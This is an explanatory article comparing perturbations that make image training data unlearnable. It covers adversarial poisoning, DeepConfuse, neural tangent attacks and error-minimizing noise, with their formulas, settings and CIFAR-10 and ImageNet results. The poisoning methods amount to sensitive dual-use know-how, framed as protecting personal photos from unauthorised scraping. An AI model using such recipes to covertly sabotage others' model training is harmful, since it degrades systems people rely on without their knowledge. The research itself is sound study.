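# Making training data unlearnable: perturbations that raise the loss compared with perturbations that create shortcuts

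## What does it mean to make data unlearnable?

Unlearnable data is training data that someone has altered, usually by changes too small to notice, so that models trained on it do badly on ordinary data. Most of the research concerns image classification, the task of giving each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They train a classifier on 50,000 of the photographs and test it on the rest. The classifier is normally a deep neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

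Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. For each batch of images, the training program uses the gradient of the loss to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the data, the network labels nearly all its training images correctly. The goal is high test accuracy, the share of held-back images that the network labels correctly. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, gets about 94.5% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gets 10%.

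A model can also fit its training images and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The generalization gap is the difference between its performance on the training data and on new data. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's aim as finding the imperceptible change to a clean training set that makes this gap largest. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a model with high accuracy on the perturbed training set and roughly chance accuracy on clean test images.

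Small changes to training data do not make it unlearnable by default. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, within the same size limit as their adversarial perturbations, and a ResNet-18 trained on these images still reached 90.5% accuracy on clean test images. The perturbation needs some structure, and the two recipes below use different kinds.

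### Who changes the data, and under what rules

The motive for making data unlearnable is to stop people from scraping it and training useful models on it without permission. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, described someone who uploads a selfie and wants it to look normal as a profile picture, but does not want a stranger's model to learn from it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, pointed to a private company that had collected more than three billion face images for commercial face recognition without consent. Fowl and colleagues described a social media company that perturbs its users' pictures before publishing them, which would protect the users and preserve the company's data advantage over competitors. When they perturbed only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect in a face-recognition dataset, accuracy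 on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

The poisoner perturbs the data before release, and the trainer trains a model on it. The literature has no settled names for these two parties. Fowl and colleagues call the trainer the "victim", while Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, call the trainer the "adversary" and the poisoner the "protector", so the same method can be called an "attack" or a "defence" depending on the paper. The perturbed data also has several names, including "unlearnable examples", "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks".

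The poisoner works under tighter constraints than the trainer. The poisoner cannot change the labels and acts only once, when the data goes online. Huang and colleagues assumed that the poisoner cannot influence training, access the rest of the training set or revise the images later. Fowl and colleagues also assumed that the poisoner does not know the trainer's architecture, starting parameters or training routine. The trainer, meanwhile, can compress, filter or restore the images, and can wait for better tools. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stressed that nobody can update data that is already public, so the perturbations have to withstand future methods as well as current ones.

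Most experiments let the poisoner perturb the whole training set. This is an easier setting than the one faced by someone protecting their own photographs, who controls only a small fraction of the training data.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearnable data from several related concepts. An adversarial example is an input perturbed to fool a model that has already been trained. A backdoor alters the training data, but the model stays accurate unless an input contains a hidden trigger. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already learned it.

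### The objective, and why it resists direct solution

Write the training images as $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation that the poisoner adds to image $i$. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be a network with parameters $\theta$ and $L$ its loss. Fowl and colleagues state the poisoner's problem as

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

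The constraint on the right describes the trainer, who picks the parameters that minimise the loss on the perturbed images. The left-hand side describes the poisoner, who wants those parameters to have the highest possible loss on clean data from the distribution $D$. The set $S$ contains the perturbations small enough to be allowed. Problems of this form are called bilevel. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) traces them to economics in the 1930s, where a leader moves first and a follower makes the best available reply.

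For a simple model such as a support vector machine, the follower's reply has an exact solution, which early poisoning work relied on. Deep networks have no such solution. To improve $\delta$ by a single gradient step, the poisoner has to know how the finished parameters would shift if the perturbations changed slightly, which requires running the entire training procedure and then differentiating back through every step. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a 1991 result by Bard that two-level problems are NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently) even when the upper objective is linear and the lower one quadratic.

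Liao and colleagues sort the approximate methods for solving this two-level problem into three families. Some methods differentiate through a short stretch of training, which introduces a bias because real training runs much longer. Others use a formula for how the optimum responds to small changes in the data, which requires inverting an enormous matrix of second derivatives. A third group rewrites the problem with a single level, which adds variables and constraints. For unlearnable data specifically, a 2019 method called DeepConfuse alternated between updating a stand-in classifier and updating a network that generates perturbations. Fowl and colleagues report that this took five to seven GPU-days on simple datasets.

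The usual 2021 description of the two-level problem as intractable now needs a qualification. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) showed how to compute the exact gradient through a full training run. The naive approach would store terabytes even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. Their algorithm keeps a few snapshots and reruns training from them to recover the rest. They used it to replace 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 training set, which cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%. Unlike in unlearnable data, the replaced images weren't limited to small changes, and their labels could change too. The result also depended partly on knowing the training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues had modified theirs to make the gradients useful, and when they used the same poisoned data with a standard version, accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 82.6%.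 A poisoner who knows nothing about the trainer's set-up would have the same difficulty, probably worse, however well they solved the two-level problem for their own network.

### Two recipes

The popular methods sidestep the two-level problem. A loss-raising perturbation starts from a crafting model, a network that the poisoner trains on clean data and then freezes. The poisoner changes each image, within the allowed size, so that this frozen model's loss on it becomes as large as possible:

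$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the frozen parameters. Fowl and colleagues named this adversarial poisoning, because it is the ordinary way of making adversarial examples, with the results used as training data. Other papers call the perturbation error-maximizing noise.

The other recipe supplies an easy pattern that goes with the label, in the hope that the trainer's model will fit the pattern and neglect the content of the picture. One way to find such a pattern is to lower a crafting model's loss. Huang and colleagues called the result error-minimizing noise and posed it as

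$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

One way to make data unlearnable is to train a crafting model for a few steps, adjust the perturbations to reduce its loss further, and repeat until its error rate falls below a threshold. Another way is to skip the crafting model and design a shortcut by adding a pattern to the images according to a rule, such as one fixed texture per class.

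Neither formula includes the trained model's loss on clean data, which the two-level objective is meant to raise. Huang and colleagues called theirs "bi-level", but Li and colleagues observe in *When Priors Backfire* that it amounts to two alternating minimisations of the same quantity. So neither method guarantees that the trained model will fail on clean data, and only experiments can show whether it does.

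### Three different losses

It is common to hear that loss-raising poisons "raise the training loss", which can mean at least three things. The table separates them.

| | Loss-raising | Loss-lowering | Designed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting model's loss on the perturbed data | rises | falls | no crafting model |
| Trainer's loss on the perturbed data, as training proceeds | falls | falls | falls |
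| Trained model's loss on clean data, if the poison works | high | high | high |

The recipes differ in direction only in the top row, which shows the loss on the crafting model. The poisoner raises or lowers this loss directly, on a network the trainer never uses. The middle row is what most people would call the training loss, and it falls in every column because the trainer minimizes it. Images perturbed to raise the loss have a high loss on the frozen crafting model, but a new network can learn to fit them. Fowl and colleagues contrast this with adversarial training, in which the trainer recomputes loss-raising perturbations against the current model at every step. Their poisons never change after release, so the trainer's model only has to fit one fixed set of images.

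Some work, such as TensorClog (2019), aimed at the middle row. TensorClog tried to shrink the gradients in the trainer's network so that training would stall. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on images perturbed by TensorClog still reached 84% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so obstructing the optimisation was a weak strategy there.

### Computing the perturbation

Both optimised recipes normally use projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from the image, the poisoner computes the gradient of the crafting model's loss with respect to the pixels, and repeats

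$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x'_t\pm\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(F(x'_t),y))\big).$$

The plus sign raises the loss and the minus sign lowers it. Each step moves every colour value up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Fowl and colleagues ran 250 such steps per image.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Huang and colleagues assumed changes of this size were invisible, based on earlier research on adversarial examples. This is more a convention than a finding about any particular photograph. Fowl and colleagues reserved the phrase "almost imperceptible" for half that budget, 4/255, and suggested lowering the budget where fidelity matters. Some designed shortcuts follow other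 limits or none. For example, one method changes a single pixel per image by any amount.

The poisoner also chooses how many different perturbations to make. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own perturbation, $x_i+\delta_i$, so the CIFAR-10 training set needs 50,000. Class-wise noise gives every image with the same label the same perturbation, $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten. Class-wise noise takes less computation to make and links each perturbation directly to a label, but it is easier to expose. Yu and colleagues preferred sample-wise noise for data from many contributors, because with class-wise noise a single leaked image could let the trainer remove the perturbation from a whole class.

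### Shortcuts, and how far the word stretches

Most explanations of why these methods work rely on shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In its best-known example, nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. Training barely penalises this rule because it is almost always right on the training photographs.

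A poisoner plants a shortcut like the grass on purpose. The perturbation correlates with the label throughout the training set but is missing from clean test images, so a network that relies on it fits its training data and fails on the test images. Yu and colleagues noted that, unlike natural shortcuts, the planted cue is too faint for people to see and is added on top of the object's real features.

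Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. Overfitting features fail even on new images from the same source as the training set, while shortcut features work on those and fail only on data of a different kind. Yu and colleagues noted that clean test images are a different kind of data from a perturbed training set. For example, a model trained on images with class-wise noise would easily classify new photographs carrying the same ten patterns. Papers on unlearnable data also use "overfit" for shortcut learning, which is mostly harmless.

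The word "shortcut" is more confusing, because papers use it in different senses. Yu and colleagues applied it to every kind of poison described above, including loss-raising ones, and *When Priors Backfire* also describes the whole field as injecting shortcuts. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, May 2026), a systematisation of the literature, reserves the word for patterns that the poisoner makes without gradients, and groups loss-raising and loss-lowering noise together as "error-based" methods. The August 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* similarly separates error-based optimisation from "structured shortcuts". Yu and colleagues' usage depends on what the trained model relies on, while the newer usage depends on how the poisoner made the pattern. Under the newer usage, a loss-lowering perturbation would not count as a shortcut even if the model relied on it to predict the label.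 In the broad sense, a shortcut is any pattern, however it was made, that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data. Whether loss-raising perturbations fit that description has to be tested by experiment.

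## How does a perturbation that raises the loss damage training?

The most literal way to raise the loss is to keep the trainer's own loss high. *TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) tries to do this by shrinking the gradients, so that training settles at a higher loss than on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the loss at the end of training rose by 300% and the test error by 272%. The images stayed very close to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.9905, where 1 means identical.

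A gradient depends on the network's current parameters as well as on the image. An image that produces almost no gradient in one network can produce an ordinary gradient in another, so the poisoner has to know a great deal about the trainer's network. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists five things the poisoner needs: the input-output pairs, the architecture, the pretrained weights, the function that sets the trainable layer's starting values, and those starting values themselves. Without all five, the effect drops drastically. The trainer's computer usually draws the starting values at random, so someone posting photographs has no way to learn them.

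*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes TensorClog as effective only when the trainer takes a known network, keeps it fixed and trains a new layer on top, and as only mildly successful even then. The ResNet-18 that still reached 84% in the comparison by Fowl and colleagues started from random parameters, so that description doesn't cover it. The methods that replaced TensorClog let the trainer's loss fall.

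### Predicting what the trainer's network will learn

Two of those methods kept the original two-level goal, a high loss on clean data after training, and were designed to estimate with less computation how the perturbations would affect the trained model.

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, built a second network, a noise generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation within the budget. Their method, DeepConfuse, repeats a two-part cycle 500 times. In the first part, an "imaginary" classifier trains from scratch on the perturbed images, while the program records its parameters and the current batch at every step. In the second part, the program goes back through the recording. At each recorded step $i$ it computes where one gradient step on the perturbed batch would take the classifier, and then changes the generator's parameters $\xi$ to raise the resulting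 classifier's loss on the clean version of the same batch:

$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha_f\nabla_{\theta}L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),y\big),\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi+\alpha_g\nabla_\xi L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big).$$

Here $g_\xi(x)$ is the perturbation for image $x$, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_g$ are step sizes. The method differentiates through one training step at each of many points along a run, rather than through the whole run. Feng and colleagues used the recording for stability, because neither network converged when they simply updated the two in turn.

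A small convolutional network reached 77.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean data and 28.77% when trained on DeepConfuse data. On MNIST, with a much larger perturbation budget (0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, far below the 10% that random guessing would get.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the classifier was fitting the noise, so they tested it on the perturbations alone. On CIFAR-10, it predicted the original image's label 78.57% of the time for perturbations generated from training images and 72.98% for those generated from test images. The generator was trained only to raise the loss on clean data, and it did so by producing noise that predicts the label.

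Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced the imaginary classifier with a formula. As a network gets wider, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel increasingly determines how it changes under gradient descent. The kernel takes two images and returns a score for how similar they are from the point of view of that class of network. For infinitely wide networks, the average prediction on $m$ validation images after training for time $t$ is

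$$\bar f(X^m;t)=K^{m,n}(K^{n,n})^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K^{n,n}t}\big)Y^n.$$

The matrix $K^{n,n}$ holds the similarities among the $n$ perturbed training images, $K^{m,n}$ holds those between validation and training images, $Y^n$ contains the training labels, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula doesn't contain the network's parameters, so the poisoner can differentiate the validation loss directly with respect to the training pixels. Yuan and Wu did so for ten projected gradient steps. This gives something like the exact solution that support vector machines allow, but for an idealised network rather than the real one.

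The choice of $t$ strongly affected the damage. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 91.92% test accuracy. When it was trained on perturbed images instead, it reached 33.29% if Yuan and Wu had computed the perturbations for $t=8$, 52.51% for $t=4096$, and 81.45% for infinite $t$. They explain that trainers stop early to avoid overfitting, so a perturbation designed to take effect at the end of an infinitely long run has little time to act.

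The perturbations also had to be computed jointly to be effective. The formula couples all the training images through $K^{n,n}$, and inverting this matrix for a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks. A ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy when they computed each image's perturbation alone, but only 39.68% with blocks of 4,000 images. Generating the CIFAR-10 perturbations took five hours, compared with several days for DeepConfuse. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) cites a later timing of 5.2 hours for the kernel method and about half an hour for adversarial poisoning under the same conditions.

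Yuan and Wu also tested a cruder idea, the 2019 Return Favor Attack, in which the poisoner trains a deliberately bad model, freezes it, and perturbs the training images to lower that model's loss. The attack barely worked, as a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images still reached 89.54% accuracy. Adversarial poisoning also uses a frozen model, but the model is a good one and the perturbations raise its loss.

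### Adversarial poisoning, step by step

Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and froze it as the crafting model. They then perturbed each training image with 250 PGD steps to raise this model's loss, applying random augmentations inside the gradient computation. They kept the original labels, so a perturbed image of a dog, which still looks like a dog, is still labeled "dog". They then trained a new network from random parameters on the perturbed images for 100 epochs.

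They used two objectives. The untargeted one is the loss-raising objective in its plain form, and the class-targeted one swaps in a wrong label:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i)\big).$$

The untargeted version pushes each image away from its true label without choosing which wrong label it moves towards. In the class-targeted version, $g$ is a permutation that maps every class to a different one, so all the images of one class move towards the same wrong label. Fowl and colleagues shifted each class three places along the list of classes, so images of cats move towards "frog" and images of frogs towards "truck".

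The class-targeted objective is a minimization, but it raises the loss for the true label. The poisoner minimizes the loss for a wrong label, so the crafting model gives that label more probability and the true label less. Zhang and colleagues therefore class such objectives as error-maximizing in their May 2026 systematisation.

Unlike the kernel method, adversarial poisoning computes each perturbation from only one image and the frozen model. Fowl and colleagues saw this as an advantage for a social media company, which receives pictures one after another. A typical CIFAR-10 run, including training the crafting model, took them about six hours on four graphics cards. They estimated that using a ready-made crafting model and running PGD only once per image would cut the time by a factor of about eight.

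At a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the untargeted poisons reached 6.25% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.56% when trained on clean data. Four other architectures reached between 6.11% and 10.98%, although the poisoner had used only a ResNet-18 to make the poisons.

### The trainer's loss falls anyway

The ResNet-18 reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed training set, even though these images had a high loss on the crafting model. When Fowl and colleagues tested the same network on the unperturbed versions of its training images, its accuracy was 6.16%.

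The 6.16% is the more surprising number because an overfitted network usually does badly on new pictures but well on the ones it has memorised. This network failed on its own training photographs once the faint perturbations were removed. Fowl and colleagues describe the perturbed images as adversarial examples for the crafting model, and the clean images as adversarial examples for the network trained on the perturbed ones.

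Both accuracies are also below the 10% expected from random guessing. A network that had learned nothing useful about clean images should score about 10%, so a lower score suggests that it had learned useful features but associated them with the wrong labels.

Fowl and colleagues based their explanation on a 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues that images contain two kinds of predictive features, robust and non-robust. Small changes to the pixels don't disturb robust features, such as the rough shape of an animal. Non-robust features also help to predict the class of ordinary photographs, but a tiny perturbation can erase them or replace them with the features of another class. Networks use non-robust features freely, though people mostly don't notice them.

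Suppose the poisoner uses PGD to push a photograph of a dog towards "cat" but keeps the label "dog". On this account, PGD succeeds by adding faint features that photographs of cats naturally contain. A new network trained on thousands of such images learns that these features mean "dog". At test time, it finds the same features in a clean photograph of a cat and classifies the cat as a dog.

But the perturbed dog still has its ears, fur and outline, and these predict the label "dog" just as well. A network that relied on them would classify clean dogs correctly, and the poison would fail. Nothing in the objective prevents this. The 6% accuracy is the evidence that the network relies on the faint features when both kinds are available.

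### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is right, the trained network should make particular mistakes. Fowl and colleagues checked this with class-targeted poisons, where they knew which class each image had been pushed towards. They compared the crafting model's predictions on the perturbed images with the new network's predictions on clean test images, and the two networks confused exactly the same pairs of classes. When the perturbations had pushed dog images towards "cat", the new network classified clean cats as dogs.

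Fowl and colleagues ran a stronger test by keeping the perturbed images and changing only their labels. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they gave each image the label that the crafting model assigned to it, so the dog pushed towards "cat" was now labelled "cat". To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on them reached 75.69% accuracy on clean test images, up from 6.25% with the original labels, when each new label was the crafting model's full list of class probabilities. With a single hard label per image, it reached 78.98%.

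The perturbed images therefore contain a lot of usable information about the classes, but it misleads the model when they are paired with their original labels. Fowl and colleagues write that the relabelled data trains models "almost as well" as clean data. That is generous, because even the better set of labels gives an accuracy about 16 points below the 94.56% from clean data.

Relabelling may be flawed as evidence because the new labels come from a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They could leak information about how that model divides up the space of images, and a new network might learn this whatever the pictures show. To check, Fowl and colleagues labelled SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, with the crafting model's CIFAR-10 predictions. A ResNet-18 trained on this data got 30.19% on CIFAR-10, and the best of the five architectures got 40.71%. The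 labels therefore do leak information, but these accuracies, three to four times chance, are still well below those from the relabelled CIFAR-10 poisons.

They also removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled, class-targeted training set to test whether a network could learn to recognise cats without seeing one. The network still classified clean photographs of cats correctly, having learned the class only from pictures of other things that the poisoner had perturbed towards "cat".

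The same network tended to classify clean frogs as trucks. The permutation had pushed cats towards "frog", so removing the cat photographs also removed every example with the new label "frog". The frog photographs were still in the set, pushed towards "truck" and labelled that way. The network had evidently also learned what frogs look like underneath the perturbation, so networks don't always ignore visible content.

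Results with different crafting models also support this explanation. Fowl and colleagues repeated the procedure with a crafting model that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore features that small perturbations can change. Raising this model's loss produced weak poisons, and a ResNet-18 trained on them still reached 81.79% accuracy. Poisons from ordinary crafting models of five other architectures worked much better, leaving a ResNet-18 with between 6.25% and 18.53% accuracy. The explanation requires poisons to transfer between architectures in this way, because the new network has to respond to the same faint features as the crafting model.

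### Does a higher loss make a stronger poison?

Up to a point, a stronger attack does more damage. The ResNet-18 reached 16.53% accuracy when the perturbations were made with 50 PGD steps instead of 250, and 9.87% with 100 steps. With the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single large step, accuracy was 76.35%.

The number of steps also helps explain an early disagreement. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues had found adversarial examples from 20-step PGD ineffective as training poisons, and that Fowl and colleagues made theirs work by using 250 steps. A few steps are normally enough to make an undefended network misclassify an image. The extra steps presumably keep adding features of the wrong class after the crafting model's prediction has changed, and a network trained from scratch relies on those features over the original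 image only if they are strong enough.

Better attacks on trained models don't necessarily make better poisons, though. Fowl and colleagues tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known alternative to PGD, and a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data still reached 48.40% accuracy. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective*, likewise found that stronger and more transferable adversarial attacks do not make stronger poisons. They also found that a leading loss-raising poison was seven times less effective when training stopped at epoch 8, so figures like 6.25% apply to a network trained to the end.

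The clearest evidence that loss and damage are not the same comes from ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the clean test accuracy that Fowl and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 with each of the two objectives.

| Perturbation of the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
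| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

The untargeted objective directly maximises the loss for the true label, yet on ImageNet it damages training much less than the class-targeted objective. The untargeted poison leaves the network with more than half of its accuracy, while the class-targeted poison removes nearly all of it, even at half the budget. On CIFAR-10 at the full budget, the two objectives are about equally effective.

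Fowl and colleagues think an untargeted attack damages training less than one that permutes the classes because it often pushes images from many classes towards the same few. Suppose it pushes equal numbers of images from 50 classes towards "ostrich". The faint ostrich features then appear under 50 labels, and a network that relied on them alone would be right one time in 50. They are of little use to the network, so it learns from the picture. Under a permutation, each class has its own target, so only one class, such as hens, moves towards "ostrich", and ostrich features reliably predict the label "hen".

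Fowl and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but it fits another observation in their paper. Some untargeted poisons did much less damage than others, depending on the random starting point of the perturbations. The researchers suggest that the starting point affects which class each image ends up in. The untargeted figures they report come from one of their more effective poisoned datasets, so a typical one would probably do less damage than the table shows.

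The crafting model's loss is therefore a rather indirect measure of what the poisoner needs. To do damage, the perturbations have to be consistent within each label, differ between labels, and resemble something that occurs in clean images of another class. The class-targeted objective produces these properties by design, while an untargeted attack produces them only if its pushes happen to be well distributed over the classes.

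### Loss-raising noise since 2025

By 2026 the class-targeted version had become a standard method under its own name. Zhang and colleagues list it as TAP, for targeted adversarial poisoning. They also define the family more broadly than Fowl and colleagues did:

$$\max_{\delta}\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

In this version the crafting model keeps training on the perturbed images while the poisoner tries to raise its loss, so the poisoner must find perturbations that are still hard to fit after the model adapts. Fowl and colleagues left out this continued training (the inner minimisation), and their poisons are easy to fit. The two formulas have rather different aims, and TAP belongs to the family mainly because of how its perturbations are made.

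Zhang and colleagues note that loss-raising noise usually works better with a separate perturbation for each image. They also describe extensions for classifiers. AAP applies the idea to contrastive learning, in which a network learns from the similarities between images without needing labels. GUE sets up a game between a perturbation generator and a classifier, similar to DeepConfuse. Fowl and colleagues acknowledged that the poisoner first needs a good model trained on clean data. Narcissus, a related poisoning method, addresses this limitation by training its crafting model on public images from a different source.

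Loss-raising noise has been less effective in recent tests than in the 2021 results. Hapuarachchi and Xiong started with a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on CIFAR-10 data with error-maximizing perturbations. It still reached 76.56% accuracy, compared with 55.32% on data from the kernel method. Earlier papers disagreed about which poison is stronger, with Yu and colleagues favoring the error-maximizing one and a 2022 paper by Fu and colleagues favoring the kernel method. Hapuarachchi and Xiong agree with Fu and colleagues but warn that the answer depends heavily on the dataset and architecture. Their result doesn't contradict the 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues got with networks trained from scratch, because a pretrained network already has good visual features before it trains on poisoned data.

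*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) argues that existing methods work only if the whole training set is perturbed and that they offer no formal guarantee. It proposes raising the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. This error is a property of the data, not of any one network, and depends on how much the classes overlap. The method computes a differentiable estimate of the Bayes error from samples, then perturbs the images in a way that provably increases it.

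This is close to the opposite of adversarial poisoning. The images that Fowl and colleagues made are easy to classify as long as the perturbations are there, and their network would probably do well on new photographs perturbed by the same process. If a perturbation makes the Bayes error high, no classifier can do well on new photographs perturbed in the same way, although a large network could still memorise its training photographs.

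## How does a perturbation become a shortcut that the model overfits?

Huang and colleagues first tried noise optimized over 20 steps to raise the loss, but it did not stop a network from learning. They then looked for noise that would lower the loss, making every training image easier to classify.

### Building error-minimizing noise

Noise can only lower the loss of some particular model, so the poisoner needs a crafting model here too. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. Their program alternately minimises the same loss over the model's parameters and over the noise. Each cycle starts with $M$ gradient steps on the parameters, each on a batch of images with their current noise attached. Then, with the parameters fixed, the program updates the noise on every training image with $T$ loss-lowering steps of PGD. It starts another cycle if the crafting model's error rate on the perturbed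 images is above a threshold. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, $M$ was 10, $T$ was 20, each PGD step was a tenth of the budget, and the threshold was 1%. The process took about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

Ten gradient steps are a small part of a single pass through 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues stress that the crafting model must take far fewer steps than in normal training, but they say little about why. This is probably because both minimisations reduce the same loss, and the model can reduce it without the noise by learning what dogs and trucks look like. If it did, the error rate would fall below the threshold while the noise contributed almost nothing. Any noise the program did add would strengthen the features that the model already used to recognise dogs, which would help the trainer.

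If the model trains only a little between noise updates, most of the reduction in loss has to come from the noise. PGD changes the images to lower the loss of a network that has learned little about them, and the network's next few training steps make it rely more on those changes. Over many cycles, this can produce an arbitrary code in which each label has its own faint pattern. The exact settings don't seem to be critical, since Huang and colleagues also got effective noise, though slightly weaker than the PGD version, from a different optimiser, L-BFGS, with 100 model steps and 200 noise steps per cycle.

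### Nothing to learn, or the wrong thing to learn

Huang and colleagues attributed the effect to the size of the loss. A network learns from an example through the gradient of the loss, and an example it already classifies with near certainty produces almost no gradient. Error-minimizing noise brings the loss close to zero in advance, so the network behaves as if there were "nothing" to learn from the image.

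The problem with this explanation is that the loss close to zero is the crafting model's. The trainer starts a new network from random parameters, which gives the ten classes roughly equal probabilities and so has a loss of about 2.3 per image. That network has plenty to learn, and it ends up classifying almost all of its perturbed training images correctly.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, tested whether a network trained on perturbed images had learned to predict labels from the perturbations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, using a separate perturbation for each image, and then moved each perturbation onto a different image. The network predicted the label of the image the perturbation came from 48.97% of the time. A network trained on clean images did so 9.97% of the time, about as often as chance.

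If the noise had merely stopped the network from learning, the first figure would also be near 10%. The result instead supports the explanation most later work adopted, that the network learns to link the noise to the label and neglects the image. However, about half of the perturbations stopped working when Wu and colleagues moved them to other images, so the noise probably depends partly on the image PGD made it for.

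Huang and colleagues had already given this second explanation, but only for class-wise noise. Their problem statement describes the aim as making the model learn a strong correlation between the noise and the labels. For sample-wise noise they kept the "nothing to learn" explanation, arguing that 50,000 different perturbations have no explicit correlation with ten labels. The moved perturbations show that a correlation can exist without being explicit.

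### One pattern per class, or one per image

The program gradually builds one pattern for each class. It adds the current "dog" pattern to a dog photograph, updates the pattern with one PGD step, and adds the updated pattern to the next dog photograph. Huang and colleagues used a single step per photograph to keep the pattern from fitting any particular one. They needed only a fifth of the training images to make the patterns, which they then added to every training image. Making the patterns took about 10% as much computation as a normal training run.

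A class-wise perturbation adds the same pattern to every image of a class, so the pattern predicts the label whatever it looks like. Even random noise works, although in the experiments by Huang and colleagues the network learned useful features for about 15 epochs before its accuracy fell. Error-minimizing patterns kept clean accuracy low throughout training. With sample-wise noise, each image gets its own perturbation, so the link to the label has to come from the optimisation, which adjusts the noise on all the images of a class to lower the same model's loss for the same label.

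Class-wise and sample-wise noise differ by degree. Huang and colleagues made two sets of class-wise patterns and gave each image one of its class's two patterns at random. Clean accuracy rose only from 16.42% to 25.41%. They point out that adding more sets would eventually produce sample-wise noise.

Class-wise patterns also work on pictures other than the ones used to make them. Huang and colleagues computed patterns on ImageNet photographs and matched the classes by eye, so that CIFAR-10 horses received the pattern for zebras and deer received the one for oxen. Three networks trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images all reached only about 10% accuracy. This makes sense if the noise works as a label code, because a pattern that lowers the loss for zebras has no particular connection with horses except that every horse in the training set carries it.

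The table gives their main results for a ResNet-18, measured as accuracy on clean test images after training on clean data and on perturbed data.

| Dataset | Classes | Sample-wise: clean → perturbed | Class-wise: clean → perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.77% → 19.93% | 94.95% → 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.96% → 14.81% | 70.50% → 3.95% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 60.42% → 12.20% | 76.52% → 2.70% |

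The noise transferred to three other architectures with similar results. The highest accuracy any of them reached on perturbed CIFAR-10 was 29.00%, by a VGG-11 on sample-wise noise.

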